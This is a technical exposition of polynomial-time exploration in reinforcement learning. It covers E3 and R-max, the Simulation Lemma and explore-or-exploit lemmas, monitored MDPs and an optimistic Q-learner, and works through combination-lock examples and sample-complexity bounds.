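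E3 takes T as an input, and its guarantee is relative to the best policy whose mixing time is at most T. A policy that earns more in the long run but has a longer mixing time is excluded unless T is raised. In MDPs where a policy's long-run reward depends on its starting state, the guarantee uses the reward from the worst starting state.

When the agent discounts later rewards by a factor γ per step, all policies become comparable, because rewards in the distant future hardly count. The horizon time then takes the place of the mixing time:

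T = (1/(1 − γ)) · log(R_max / (ε(1 − γ)))

Here R_max is the highest average reward of any state. With γ = 0.99, R_max = 1 and ε = 0.1, T is 691 steps. A discounting agent can't make up for early mistakes the way an agent maximising its long-run average can, because the early steps count most. With discounting, Kearns and Singh therefore guarantee only that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the agent stops in some state and outputs a policy whose value *from that state* is within ε of the best possible.

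Kakade (2003), in *On the Sample Complexity of Reinforcement Learning*, considers mixing irrelevant to how E3 behaves, which seems right because the agent only plans T steps ahead. One can therefore fix T and ask whether the agent collects nearly the best T-step reward. Langford restates the theorem this way, without assuming anything about mixing, and notes that it then also holds in deterministic worlds. The mixing time matters for turning good T-step behaviour into a good long-run average.

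Later work on average reward often uses other measures of how slowly an environment yields reward. Zurek and Chen, in *Span-Based Optimal Sample Complexity for Weakly Communicating and General Average Reward MDPs*, use the span H, which is roughly how much more total reward the optimal policy collects from its best starting state than from its worst. Their bound grows as N · k · H/ε², but it assumes that the learner can sample any action in any state. *Finding good policies in average-reward Markov Decision Processes without prior knowledge* (2024) proves that no bound polynomial in H is possible if the agent must instead reach each state through its own actions. Its algorithm for that setting has a bound that depends on the diameter, the expected travel time between the two states hardest to connect.

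### The algorithm step by step

Kearns and Singh attach rewards to states, with averages between 0 and R_max and variance at most Var_max. For each state the agent records the average reward so far, how often it has tried each action, and where each action led. At the start no state is known. The agent then follows four rules:

1. In a state that is not known, take the action tried least often there, breaking ties at random. Kearns and Singh call this balanced wandering.
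2. Once the agent has tried a state's actions often enough, the state becomes known, and balanced wandering never happens there again.
3. On reaching a known state, compute two T-step plans from the records. The exploitation plan maximises expected reward, and the exploration plan aims for a state that is not known.
4. If the exploitation plan's expected return (its reward over the T steps) is within ε/2 of the optimum, follow it for T steps (or, with discounting, stop and output it). Otherwise follow the exploration plan for T steps. On entering a state that is not known, go back to rule 1 at once.

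For now, suppose that someone has told the agent what the optimum is.

The agent plans in a known-state model, which contains the known states, the agent's estimates of the transition probabilities between them, and one extra state, s0, that represents all other states. In the model, any transition out of the known states leads to s0, and no action leads out of s0. For the exploitation plan, s0 gives zero reward. This assumption is deliberately pessimistic. The real rewards outside the known states may be high but can't be negative, so apart from estimation error the plan will earn at least as much reward as the agent expects. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Lecture Note 9* describes E3 with costs instead of rewards, and gives the corresponding state the highest possible cost for the same reason.

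For the exploration plan the agent swaps the rewards, so that s0 pays R_max and every known state pays 0. The transition probabilities stay as they were. Both plans come from the same calculation, value iteration, which works backwards from the last step:

U_t(i) = R(i) + max_a Σ_j P(j | i, a) · U_(t+1)(j)

U_t(i) is the most the agent can expect to collect from step t onwards if it is in state i, and U_(T+1) is zero everywhere. With discounting, the exploitation plan has a factor γ in front of the sum. For a fixed number of actions, the calculation takes on the order of N²T operations and requires no steps in the environment.

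Rewarding every step in s0 makes the planner maximise the expected *time* spent there rather than the chance of arriving. It can then prefer a plan with a smaller chance of arriving early to one with a larger chance of arriving late. The chosen plan's chance of escaping the known states could be up to T times smaller than the best possible, which would worsen the bound but leave it polynomial. Langford avoids this problem by giving a single reward of 1 for the action that leaves the known states, so a plan's value equals its chance of escape.

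### The two plans on a combination lock

The combination lock with two actions and 20 correct moves has N = 21 states, numbered from 0. If the first j states, 0 to j − 1, are known, the model matches the real lock except that the correct action in state j − 1 leads to s0.

| Known so far | Exploitation plan | Exploration plan |
|---|---|---|
| First j states | Expected reward 0; every plan ties | Right action j times; reaches state j with probability 1 |
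| All 21 states | Right action 20 times; collects the reward | Chance of escape 0, since no unknown state remains |

With j states known, the exploitation plan gives the agent no more guidance than the Q table gives an ε-greedy agent that has never seen a reward. The exploration plan can still guide it because that plan doesn't depend on reward. The agent follows it to state j and then tries whichever action it has tried less there. A wrong action sends it back to the start, but it can return to state j in exactly j steps. For j = 10, that is 10 steps, compared with an average of 2,046 for a random walk.

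Kakade shows that in a deterministic MDP like this lock, where an agent needs to try each action only once, it needs at most N · k explorations of at most T steps each. With T = 21, that is at most 882 steps, compared with about two million for the random walk. This bound is higher than the 230 steps of the agent with a notebook because it covers every deterministic MDP of this size, not only locks. An agent that tried each action 100 times would need at most about 88,000 steps, still far fewer than the random walk.

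The exploration plan also works when actions are noisy. Suppose the right action succeeds 90% of the time and otherwise sends the agent back to the start. With ten states known, the plan is still to take the right action every time. An agent following it reaches state 10 within 20 steps with probability 70%, compared with 0.2% for an agent choosing at random.

Suppose that state 0 gives a small reward. The exploitation plan will be to take the wrong action forever and collect that reward. If the optimum is much higher, the agent rejects this plan and keeps exploring. If the small reward is within ε/2 of the optimum, the agent accepts the plan and never opens the lock, which is the correct decision at that accuracy. Kearns and Singh stress that E3 builds a complete model of the environment only in the worst case.

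### The Simulation Lemma

Outside a deterministic lock the agent's estimates are never exact, and small errors could add up over T steps. The Simulation Lemma gives the accuracy that suffices. Let G_max be the largest possible T-step return, which is at most R_max if the return is an average over the T steps and at most T · R_max if it is a discounted sum. Suppose every average reward and every transition probability in the model is within η of its true value. If η is on the order of

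(ε / (N · T · G_max))²

then a policy's return in the model is within ε of its return in the real environment. In the discounted case this holds for every policy, and in the undiscounted case for those that mix in time.

The square comes from rare transitions. An error of η barely matters when a transition has probability 0.5, but when the probability is η, the error can double it or reduce it to zero. Kearns and Singh deal with this by choosing a threshold β and calling a transition small if its true probability is at most β. From any state there are at most N small transitions, so over T steps the agent takes one with probability at most βNT, and paths that include one contribute at most βNT · G_max to the return. In the model the same transitions have probability at most β + η, so the true and modeled contributions differ by at most (2β + η) · N · T · G_max.

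On every other path, each step's probability is off by a factor between 1 − η/β and 1 + η/β, and the whole path's probability by that factor to the power T. Raising the threshold β reduces this error but increases the error from small transitions. Setting β = √η limits both errors. The small transitions then contribute an error of at most 3√η · N · T · G_max, and the remaining paths are accurate enough if √η is at most about ε/(4T · G_max). Both conditions hold when √η is on the order of ε/(N · T · G_max), which gives the square above.

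Estimating a probability to within η takes on the order of 1/η² samples, so the number of tries involves the square of a square. This is Kearns and Singh's threshold for a known state, where O(...) means at most a constant multiple of what stands in the brackets:

m_known = O((N · T · G_max / ε)^4 · Var_max · log(1/δ))

The threshold for a single state therefore grows with the fourth power of the number of states. For N = T = 10, G_max = 1 and ε = 0.1, the bracketed term is 1,000 and the threshold is about 10^12 tries, ignoring constants, the variance and the logarithm.

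If rewards have no variance, the printed formula gives a threshold of zero, but the agent would still have to estimate the transition probabilities. Var_max should therefore be read as at least some positive constant. Also, the paper's definition requires m_known tries of each *action*, whereas its description of the algorithm requires m_known visits to the *state*. These requirements differ by a factor of about k, which Kearns and Singh treat as a constant.

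Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, examine the form in which textbooks now give the lemma. If the rewards are exact and lie between 0 and 1, and the model's next-state probabilities differ from the true ones by a total of ε_T, this form bounds the error in a policy's value by

γ · ε_T / (2(1 − γ)²)

For γ = 0.99 and ε_T = 0.1, this bound is 495, although no policy can be worth more than 100. It is so loose because the usual proof adds more misplaced probability at every step, even after the total exceeds 1. Lobel and Parr instead track how much the true and modelled distributions still overlap, and get a bound of 83. This bound can't be improved, because they construct a pair of MDPs that attains it. The improvement hardly helps E3, though, because the agent needs small errors, and for those the old bound is nearly exact. At ε_T = 0.001, the old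 bound is 4.95 and the new one is 4.72.

*Explicit Explore, Exploit, or Escape (E4)* (2021) extends the lemma to safety costs. It adds these costs to E3's model and proves that a known state's records are then good enough to predict a policy's costs as well as its rewards.

### The Explore or Exploit Lemma

An accurate model of the known states would be of little use if neither plan in it were any good. The Explore or Exploit Lemma rules this out. Take any set of known states, any starting state among them, any horizon T and any α between 0 and 1. Then at least one of the following is true:

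- some policy that collects reward only in the known states has a T-step return within α of the optimum for the whole MDP;
- some policy leaves the known states within T steps with probability above α/G_max.

To prove this, let π be the best T-step policy in the real MDP, and divide the paths it might follow into those that stay within the known states and those that leave. The paths that stay have the same probabilities and rewards in the known-state model as in the real MDP, so they contribute no more than π's return in that model. If this return is within α of the optimum, π is the good exploitation policy. If it isn't, the paths that stay contribute less than the optimum minus α, so the paths that leave contribute more than α. No path has a return above G_max, so the paths that leave have a total probability above α/G_max, and π is itself the good exploration policy.

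Langford gives the lemma in additive form for per-step rewards between 0 and 1. The best total reward within the known states, plus T times the best chance of leaving them, is at least the best total reward in the whole MDP.

This lemma is the main reason E3 avoids exponential time. The guaranteed chance of escape, α/G_max, doesn't depend on N. If G_max = 1 and the known states fall short of the optimum by 0.1, some plan escapes them with probability at least 0.1, whether it has to cross five known states or five hundred. A random walk has no such guarantee. On the lock, its chance of leaving the first j states in j steps is 1 in 2^j, however large the reward beyond them.

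The lemma also lets the agent ignore some states. If even the best plan rarely reaches a state, that state can't add much to any policy's return. In *Robust PAC Learning of Concurrent Stochastic Games*, He and Parker (2026) similarly compute exploration plans that lead to insufficiently tried combinations of state and action, but in games where two players move at once. They seek a policy for each player from which neither would gain much by deviating, and their algorithm has to model every relevant combination accurately before it stops, including those that are hard to reach. Their bound therefore has p_reach, the smallest probability of reaching any relevant combination, in the denominator. The bound becomes useless if one of these combinations is almost unreachable, whereas E3 would ignore that combination.

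### Counting the explorations

Exploration must eventually end, by the pigeonhole principle. A state becomes known once the agent has taken m_known steps of balanced wandering from it. With N states, at least one is therefore known after N(m_known − 1) + 1 such steps, and all are known after N · m_known, even if the steps are scattered over a long run.

The agent explores only when the exploitation plan falls short of the optimum by more than ε/2. Setting α = ε/2 in the lemma, each attempt then reaches an unknown state with probability at least ε/(2G_max). With ε = 0.1 and G_max = 1, that is one attempt in twenty. Every success brings at least one more step of balanced wandering, and there is room for only N · m_known of those. A standard bound on repeated trials shows that, with high probability, the agent makes no more than

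O((G_max / ε) · N · log(N/δ) · m_known)

attempts. Each lasts at most T steps, so in the discounted case the total is

O((N · T · G_max / ε) · log(N/δ) · m_known)

Ignoring logarithms, the bound grows as N^5, because one factor of N appears here and four more come from m_known. The bound also grows as the fifth power of the horizon T, of G_max and of 1/ε. If G_max is as large as T · R_max, the bound grows as T^10. For a fixed number of actions, computing time grows as N^7, because the agent has to redo its planning for each attempt.

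In the undiscounted case, the agent must keep exploiting after it finds a good plan, until the high returns from exploitation outweigh the low returns from exploration. This multiplies the bound by a further G_max/ε but leaves N^5 unchanged.

The guarantee can fail in three ways, and Kearns and Singh allow each a probability of δ/3. The agent's sample from some known state may be misleading, its explorations may fail many times in a row, or, in the undiscounted case, its exploitation plans may by chance earn less than expected.

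With T held fixed, doubling the number of states multiplies the bound by 32. A longer lock also needs a longer horizon, so on locks the bound grows as N^10, and doubling the length multiplies it by 1,024. Doubling the length roughly squares the random walk's time, so that time eventually exceeds the bound, but only on long locks. With T = N, G_max = 1 and ε = 0.1, and ignoring constants, logarithms and the variance, the bound is 10^5 · N^10. The random walk's 2^N doesn't exceed this until N is about 80, when both are above 10^24 steps. On locks short enough for a computer to run the number of steps in the bound, the theorem alone therefore gives no reason to prefer E3 to a random walk. The reason to prefer E3 is how the algorithm behaves, as in the count of 882 steps above.

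### Exploring without knowing the optimum

In practice the agent doesn't know the optimal return, which it would use only to decide whether its exploitation plan is good enough. The Explore or Exploit Lemma gives it another way to decide. The agent first computes the exploration plan and its chance of reaching s0 within T steps. If that chance is above ε/(2G_max), the agent explores. Otherwise, the lemma guarantees that the exploitation plan is close to optimal, so the agent follows it. On the lock with j states known, the chance of reaching s0 is 1, so the agent explores until no state is left to find.

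This keeps the bound polynomial, but it makes the agent explore every state it can reach with reasonable probability before it exploits anything. In the lock whose first state gives a small reward, the agent would explore to the end of the chain even if that reward were already near the optimum.

Kearns and Singh also suggest a more practical variant. When the agent reaches a known state after t total steps, it follows the exploration plan with a probability such as 1/t and the exploitation plan otherwise. They expect this to remain polynomial, but 1/t looks too small. The expected number of exploration attempts is at most 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/t, which is only about log t, so if the exploitation plans never leave the known states, M attempts take on the order of e^M steps. On a long lock, the number of steps would again grow exponentially. With a probability of 1/√t, it would grow only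 as the square of M for a given horizon. This error affects only the variant, not the main theorem.

If the mixing time is also unknown, the agent can run the whole algorithm for T = 1, then T = 2, and so on. If a run with horizon T takes P(T) steps, all the runs up to that point take at most T · P(T), which is still polynomial. Kearns and Singh wouldn't build it that way, because no run uses the records from the others. A sensible program would share one model among the runs.

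### The authors' caveats

Kearns and Singh assume that the agent always observes exactly which state it is in. The definition of a known state depends on this assumption, since the agent needs to recognise a state to count its visits to it. A robot that can't tell two corridors apart would mix their records, and the averages might describe neither corridor.

E3 is also tabular. What the agent learns in one state doesn't carry over to others, so it has to visit each state enough times for that state to become known. Kearns and Singh left very large state spaces to future work. *Explicit Explore-Exploit Algorithms in Continuous State Spaces* (2019) extended the approach to large or infinite state spaces. Its version keeps a set of candidate models and eliminates those that the data contradict, instead of counting visits.

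Kearns and Singh describe their bounds as "far too large" to show that the algorithm is practically relevant, and say that they did not seriously try to minimise them. They expected an implementation to do considerably better on natural problems. Kakade also calls the bounds somewhat loose, and points out that Kearns and Singh mainly wanted to show that polynomial time was possible. Later analyses showed that far fewer tries per state are enough.

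The technique of switching to exploration at the edge of what the agent has learned is still used. In *Asymptotically Optimal Regret for Reinforcement Learning without Horizon Dependence*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reserve the last part of each episode for exploration, but the agent uses that part only if its plan has led to a state-action pair it has not yet learned.

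## How R-max reaches polynomial time by optimism

R-max is a learning algorithm that gets a guarantee like E3's from one plan instead of two. The agent assumes that any action it hasn't tried often enough leads to the highest possible reward forever after, and plans to maximize its reward. If the best plan includes such an action, the agent explores by following it, and otherwise it exploits. Brafman and Tennenholtz gave the full proof in *R-max* (2002), which expands their conference paper *R-MAX* (2001). Several algorithms already used optimism, but a well-known 1996 survey of reinforcement learning listed it under "Ad-Hoc Techniques", and Brafman and Tennenholtz set out to justify it formally.

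### The optimistic model

The model contains the N real states and one fictitious state, G0. It has an entry for every action in every state, which the agent marks as unknown or known. (E3 marks whole states.) At the start every entry is unknown, and every action, including those in G0, pays R_max and leads to G0 with certainty. Nothing leads out of G0, so the agent expects R_max at every step from its first unknown action onwards. It then repeats four steps:

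1. Compute the plan that earns the most over the next T steps in the model.
2. Follow the plan for T steps, or until a new entry becomes known.
3. On taking an action in a state for the first time, write the reward into that entry. One observation is enough because Brafman and Tennenholtz assume fixed rewards. After every try, note which state followed.
4. Once an entry has K1 of these notes, mark it as known, replace its transition to G0 with the observed frequencies, and plan again.

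E3's exploration plan also gives the maximum reward to everything outside the known states, but it sets the rewards of the known states to zero. R-max keeps the known states' rewards, so the agent can use a single calculation to compare what it could earn there with what it might find elsewhere.

Brafman and Tennenholtz print the number of samples as

K1 = max(⌈(4NT · R_max/ε)³⌉, ⌈−6 ln³(δ/(6Nk²))⌉) + 1

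with ε and δ as in E3. (The k² is there because the algorithm also covers games, in which an entry belongs to a pair of actions, one for each player.) For N = T = 10, R_max = 1 and ε = 0.1, the first term is 6.4 × 10^10. E3's threshold came to about 10^12 before constants.

The power is three instead of E3's four mainly because Brafman and Tennenholtz improved the Simulation Lemma. Their proof replaces the true transition probabilities with the estimated ones one step at a time. If each estimate is off by at most η, each replacement changes the path probabilities by at most Nη in total, so T replacements change the average reward by at most NTη · R_max. An accuracy of ε/(NT · R_max) is therefore enough, whereas E3's proof needed roughly the square of that.

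The coefficient 6 in the second term looks like a mistake. The proof needs 2 · exp(−K1^(1/3)/2) to be below δ/(3Nk²), so K1 must exceed 8 ln³(6Nk²/δ). Halpern, Rong and Saxena (2014) use 8 in *MDPs with Unawareness*, though they attribute it to a difference in their setting. The choice of coefficient hardly matters, because the first term is usually far larger. In the example above, with k = 2 and δ = 0.05, the second term is about 3,700.

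### A complete run on the combination lock

Take the lock with two actions and 20 correct moves, which pays 1 on the last of them, and let T = 21 and R_max = 1. If the agent knows that the lock is deterministic, one try per action is enough, so K1 can be 1. Suppose the agent is unlucky and tries the wrong action first in every state. It gets through the first three states like this:

| Step | State | Action | Reason | Result |
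|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Wrong | Both actions unknown, so they tie | Back to 0 |
| 2 | 0 | Right | Only unknown action here | Reaches 1 |
| 3 | 1 | Wrong | Both unknown | Back to 0 |
| 4 | 0 | Right | Known route to state 1 | Reaches 1 |
| 5 | 1 | Right | Only unknown action here | Reaches 2 |
| 6 | 2 | Wrong | Both unknown | Back to 0 |
| 7–8 | 0, then 1 | Right, right | Known route to state 2 | Reaches 2 |
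| 9 | 2 | Right | Only unknown action here | Reaches 3 |

After step 6, the agent's best plan is to make two known moves that give no reward and then take the unknown action in state 2. In its model, this plan is worth 19 over the next 21 steps. No policy can actually collect a total reward of more than 1 in that time, but the overestimate sends the agent where it needs to explore.

In the worst case, R-max takes exactly as many steps as the agent with a notebook. A failed visit to state i takes i + 1 steps and the final walk takes n, for a total of n(n + 3)/2, which is 65 steps at n = 10 and 230 at n = 20.

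| Correct moves needed | R-max, worst case | R-max, average if ties are random | Random choice, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 65 | 56 | 2,046 |
| 20 | 230 | 211 | 2,097,150 |
| 40 | 860 | 821 | 2.2 × 10^12 |

Lucky guesses save R-max little time. If the agent guesses right in states 0 to 4 and wrong in state 5, it returns to the start with five untried actions on its route. R-max still assumes that each of them earns the maximum reward, so the agent tries them all before it gets back to state 5. Only an unbroken run of right guesses at the very end of the lock saves any steps, about n − 1 on average.

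The agent also keeps exploring after it first collects the reward, because the actions in the last state are still unknown. If both lead back to the start, trying them takes another 22 steps at n = 20. In the worst case, the model is complete after 252 steps, and the agent then opens the lock repeatedly.

These totals depend on K1 = 1. With ε = 0.01, the printed formula would require R-max to try each action about 5 × 10^15 times. On a lock this short, the random walk would find the reward long before R-max had tried the first state's actions that often.

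### Why one plan is enough

Brafman and Tennenholtz call the central result the implicit explore or exploit lemma. Take any set of unknown entries, any starting state and any α between 0 and 1, and let the agent follow the best T-step plan in its optimistic model. Then at least one of the following is true:

- the plan's average reward in the real environment is within α of the optimum;
- the agent plays an unknown entry within T steps with probability at least α/R_max.

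Suppose for now that the known entries are exact, and let p be the probability that the agent plays an unknown entry during the T steps. The proof comes down to two inequalities:

optimum ≤ plan's value in the model ≤ plan's real value + p · R_max

The first holds because the model's known entries are correct and its unknown entries give the maximum reward, so the best plan in the model has at least as high a value as the best plan in reality. The second holds because the model and the environment differ only on paths that include an unknown entry. The agent follows such a path with probability p, and the average reward along it is off by at most R_max. If p is below α/R_max, the plan's real value is therefore less than α below the optimum.

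With R_max = 1 and α = 0.05, a plan that falls more than 0.05 short of the optimal reward has at least a 5% chance of reaching something unknown. E3's lemma gives similar odds but guarantees only that one of two different plans is good, and the agent must work out which. R-max uses the same plan to explore and to exploit, so the agent never needs to know which it is doing, or what the optimal reward is.

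Exploration ends by the same counting argument as in E3, except that the agent now has Nk entries to learn (without an opponent), each needing K1 tries. With α proportional to ε, and ignoring logarithms, the number of exploratory steps is at most on the order of

k · (NT · R_max/ε)^4

E3's bound has a fifth power in the same place.

The full theorem allows for estimation errors and bad luck. After a number of steps polynomial in N, k, T, 1/ε and 1/δ, R-max attains, with probability at least 1 − δ, an expected average reward within 2ε of that of the best policy whose ε-return mixing time is at most T. The theorem assumes that the agent always recognises which state it is in and knows R_max in advance. The agent also needs N, k and T as inputs, but if T is unknown it can try T = 1, 2, 3, ..., as in E3.

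As with E3, the benchmark is a policy's reward from its *worst* starting state. Brafman and Tennenholtz defend this with an example in which one wrong action takes the agent to a very poor state. A learner can't know the action is bad until it tries it, so if there is no way back, no algorithm could guarantee the higher reward. They consider the theorem most interesting when the agent can reach any state from any other.

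### Playing against an opponent

The proof also works for zero-sum stochastic games, in which two players choose actions at the same time in each state. The pair of actions determines the rewards and the probabilities of the next state, and one player's gain is the other's loss. An MDP is the special case in which the opponent has only one action. Brafman and Tennenholtz's earlier *Near-optimal polynomial time algorithm for learning in certain classes of stochastic games* (2000) extended E3's approach to games in which a single player controls the transitions. The difficulty, they wrote, is that an opponent can withhold information by rarely or never playing certain actions.

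A small game shows how this defeats an explicit switch. The agent chooses up or down and the opponent chooses left or right. The agent's rewards lie between 0 and 1, and it has yet to see what up pays against right:

| | Opponent plays left | Opponent plays right |
|---|---|---|
| Agent plays up | 0 in game A, 1 in game B | Unknown |
| Agent plays down | 0.5 | 0.5 |

An agent that explores whenever an entry is unknown will play up. In game A the opponent can answer with left every time, so the agent gets no reward and learns nothing, though down would have given it 0.5. A more careful agent might explore only when it can force its way to an unknown entry. It can never do that in these games, so it exploits, and because it counts the unknown entry as zero, it plays down in both. In game B it then gets only 0.5, even if up would give it 1 against both replies.

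R-max fills in the unknown entry with 1 and chooses the action with the highest worst-case reward. In game A it plays down, which is the best the agent can guarantee regardless of the unknown entry's true value. In game B it plays up, and the agent collects 1 if the opponent answers with left or learns the missing reward if the opponent answers with right. In general, an opponent can keep the agent ignorant only by staying within the known entries, where the model is accurate and the agent receives what it expected. The agent may therefore play well forever without completing its model.

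In games, R-max's guarantee covers the reward the agent could secure against a perfect opponent, not the most it could win from a weak one. *Provable Self-Play Algorithms for Competitive Reinforcement Learning* (2020) points out that this kind of guarantee can't be turned into the kind of self-play algorithm it studies. The guarantee also requires the agent to see which action the opponent took.

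In *Online Reinforcement Learning in Stochastic Games*, Wei, Hong and Lu (2017) knew of only one other algorithm, R-max, with a regret bound for average-reward games against an arbitrary opponent. Their algorithm is also optimistic and has a much better bound. If the players visit every state within a bounded average time whatever they do, its regret grows as the square root of the number of steps. Under the weaker assumption that the agent always has some way to reach every state, the regret grows as the two-thirds power. They need one of these assumptions because an opponent might otherwise lock the agent into a bad state before it learns to avoid it.

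### When the assumed maximum is wrong

The first inequality in the proof fails if the agent's value for R_max is too low. Suppose that, in the lock with 20 correct moves, the wrong action in state 0 now gives a reward of 0.1 each time, and the last state gives 1 at every step the agent stays there. With T = 100, opening the lock earns 80 and staying at the start earns 10. If the agent assumes a maximum of 0.05, it values unknown actions at no more than 5 over 100 steps. Once it has found the action that gives 0.1, it repeats that action forever. More time doesn't help, because the agent collects no evidence that could correct its assumption.

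Brafman and Tennenholtz believed that the agent could do without knowing R_max by raising its estimate whenever it receives a reward at least as high, but they warned that too small an estimate might not encourage enough exploration. Suppose that the agent in the example raises its estimate to 0.12 on seeing the 0.1. It then values the unknown action in state 16 at 84 × 0.12 = 10.08, which is still enough to justify the trip from the start, but it values one in state 17 at only 83 × 0.12 = 9.96, which is not. A single wrong guess in state 17 therefore ends the search, three states short of the reward. If the agent had doubled its estimate to 0.2 instead, it would have opened the lock.

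Halpern and colleagues fix this by raising the estimate whether or not the agent has seen a larger reward. Their algorithm runs R-max with small guesses for R_max, N, k and T, then restarts indefinitely, raising every guess by one each time, so all the guesses are eventually high enough. Between restarts, the agent follows the policy it has just computed for long enough to keep its average reward up.

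Overestimating R_max prolongs exploration but doesn't prevent learning. If the last state of the lock above gave no reward, the true maximum would be 0.1. An agent that assumed 0.1 would give up on the chain after its first wrong guess beyond the start, because no distant state could make up for the steps needed to reach it. An agent that assumed 1 would search the whole chain, which takes about 230 steps in the worst case, and find nothing. Noisy transitions make the effect of overestimating much larger. K1 grows as the cube of R_max and the bound on exploratory steps as its fourth power, so assuming a maximum ten times too high multiplies the bound by 10,000.

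Strehl, Li and Littman (2009), in *Reinforcement Learning in Finite MDPs*, give a finer bound on how much exploration excess optimism causes. In their discounted version of R-max, the designer can give each unknown action its own starting value, as long as it is not below the action's true value. The bound then counts only the actions whose starting value is at least the true value of their state minus ε. Actions with lower starting values add nothing to the bound, because the agent never has to try them. Without prior information, every starting value is the maximum, so the bound counts every action.

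Optimism also applies only to actions the agent can list. Halpern and colleagues study agents that know there are actions they haven't discovered and can spend steps searching for them. In one example, the agent knows that a better action exists and what its reward is, but the t-th search finds it with probability only 1/(t + 1)². The probability that the agent hasn't found the action stays above one half no matter how many times it searches, so no algorithm can guarantee near-optimal reward.

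Rao and Whiteson argue that R-max performs poorly in practice because it explores at random within each state until the state's entries become known. If K1 is 100, an action that has led somewhere useless 99 times still has the same transition in the model as one the agent has never tried. R-max records those 99 tries but doesn't use them until the hundredth. Simply starting an agent's values too high has a different drawback, according to *The many faces of optimism*, because very high values take a long time to come down, whereas in R-max they come down all at once when the entry becomes known.

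### Rewards the agent cannot always see

An optimistic agent can correct its overestimates of reward only if it observes the rewards for its actions. *Beyond Optimism* (Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling, 2024) studies monitored MDPs, in which every reward counts toward the agent's return but the agent doesn't always observe it. For instance, a household robot may get feedback only when its owner is at home.

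Their example is a corridor with a small coin at the left end, a large coin at the right end and a button in between. The agent starts near the left end. It sees what a coin is worth only if it has first pushed the button, which carries a penalty. The best policy is to take the large coin without pushing the button. An optimistic agent assumes that both coins are worth the maximum, so it takes the nearer one and avoids the penalty. Because it doesn't observe the reward, its estimate doesn't change, and it keeps returning to the small coin forever. Adding many other rewards that the agent can see doesn't solve the problem. Parisi and colleagues name R-max among the methods that can fail in this way, and posterior sampling has the same weakness.

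The implicit explore or exploit lemma still holds in the corridor, since the agent keeps reaching an entry whose reward it doesn't know. But the counting argument fails, because it requires the agent to learn something from every such visit. The agent has to push the button to learn what the coins are worth, and no optimistic plan includes an action that gives up reward and can only reveal information.

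To fix this, Parisi and colleagues again separate exploring from exploiting. Their agent sets as its goal the state-action pair it has tried least, counting a coin with the monitor on separately from the same coin with the monitor off. It heads for the goal if log t divided by the goal's count is above a threshold, where t is the number of steps so far, and otherwise exploits. Parisi and colleagues prove that the agent converges to an optimal policy if every reward is observable under some condition, but not how quickly.

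Some rewards may never be observable, and an agent that stays optimistic about them will keep pursuing them forever. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues, 2025) therefore has the agent pessimistically assume the lowest possible reward wherever it has never seen one. Pessimism alone would discourage the agent from looking for unseen rewards, so it sets aside some episodes purely for observing. In these episodes it receives an internal bonus for reaching rewards it hasn't yet seen, and the bonus shrinks with each failed attempt. This way the agent is optimistic about seeing rewards, and it can always check whether it has seen one.

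This gave the first polynomial bound for monitored MDPs. The bound is relative to the best policy under the pessimistic assumption, and it grows in inverse proportion to the smallest non-zero probability of observing a reward. The algorithm beat Parisi and colleagues' method on 43 of 48 benchmark tasks and matched it on the other five. Where some rewards are never observable, part of its advantage comes from how the older method sets its initial reward estimates. Kazemipour and colleagues note that the older method would also converge in these cases if its initial estimates were low. They also compare their two kinds of episode to Kearns and Singh's separate plans for exploring and exploiting, and think a single objective covering both would be more elegant.

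Mohammedalamen and Bowling (2025), in *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)*, used a neural network to predict unseen rewards from similar situations in which the agent did see them. They tested it on a simulated plant-watering robot that could ask for feedback at a penalty of 0.2 per step. With the network's predictions, the robot soon learned to water the plants without asking, whereas a robot that counted unseen rewards as zero kept asking at every step. The network could also extend rewards to situations where they didn't apply. To limit these errors, Mohammedalamen and Bowling trained several reward models and had the robot plan for the most pessimistic of them.

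## Whether memory alone is enough

E3 and R-max each combine counts, a learned model and a planner, so their guarantees don't show which of these parts an agent needs. Among simpler agents, a greedy Q-learner can find a goal in polynomial time without counts, a model or a bonus, while an agent that keeps an exact count of everything it has tried can still need exponential time.

### A cost for every step

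The Q-learner comes from Koenig and Simmons (1993), in *Complexity Analysis of Real-Time Reinforcement Learning*. Earlier work had concluded that an agent starting from nothing needed exponential time, as in Whitehead's random walk, unless its designer added something to the algorithm, such as Thrun's counters. Koenig and Simmons left the algorithm alone and changed the rewards. Their agent receives −1 for every step and nothing for reaching the goal. Every entry of its Q table starts at zero, it always takes the action with the highest entry, and after each step it makes the update

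Q(s, a) ← −1 + max_b Q(s′, b)

This is ordinary Q-learning with a learning rate of 1 and no discounting. Actions must be deterministic, the agent must recognise which state it is in, and it must be able to reach every state from every other. The goal always has value zero.

Under these rewards, zero is an optimistic value because every action is worth −1 or less. An action that leads straight to the goal is worth −1, and one that leaves the agent d steps away is worth −(d + 1). Trying an action lowers its entry in the Q table to −1 or less, while untried actions stay at zero. The table therefore records which actions the agent has tried, and the greedy agent prefers the untried ones. If the only reward is at the goal, tried and untried actions all stay at zero, and the same agent takes a random walk.

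The smallest interesting combination lock has three states: 0, 1 and the goal. Here is the agent's run if it is unlucky with every tie:

| Step | State | Action | New entry for that action | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Wrong (tie) | −1 + 0 = −1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | Right | −1 + 0 = −1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | Wrong (tie) | −1 − 1 = −2 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | Wrong (tie) | −1 − 1 = −2 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | Right | −1 + 0 = −1 | 1 |
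| 6 | 1 | Right | −1 + 0 = −1 | Goal |

The agent wastes step 4. By then both entries in state 0 are −1, so it can tell that it has tried both actions but not that one of them led nowhere. An agent that also recorded where each action led would have needed five steps.

A short calculation shows that this waste is limited. Let U(s) be the highest entry in state s, assuming for now that every action moves the agent to a different state. When the agent goes from s to s′, the entry it used changes from U(s) to U(s′) − 1, so the table's sum changes by U(s′) − U(s) − 1. Each step starts where the last one ended, so over a run the U terms cancel except for the last. U is zero at the goal, so when the agent gets there, the table sums to exactly minus the number of steps. In the trace, the final entries are −2, −1, −2 and −1, which sum to −6.

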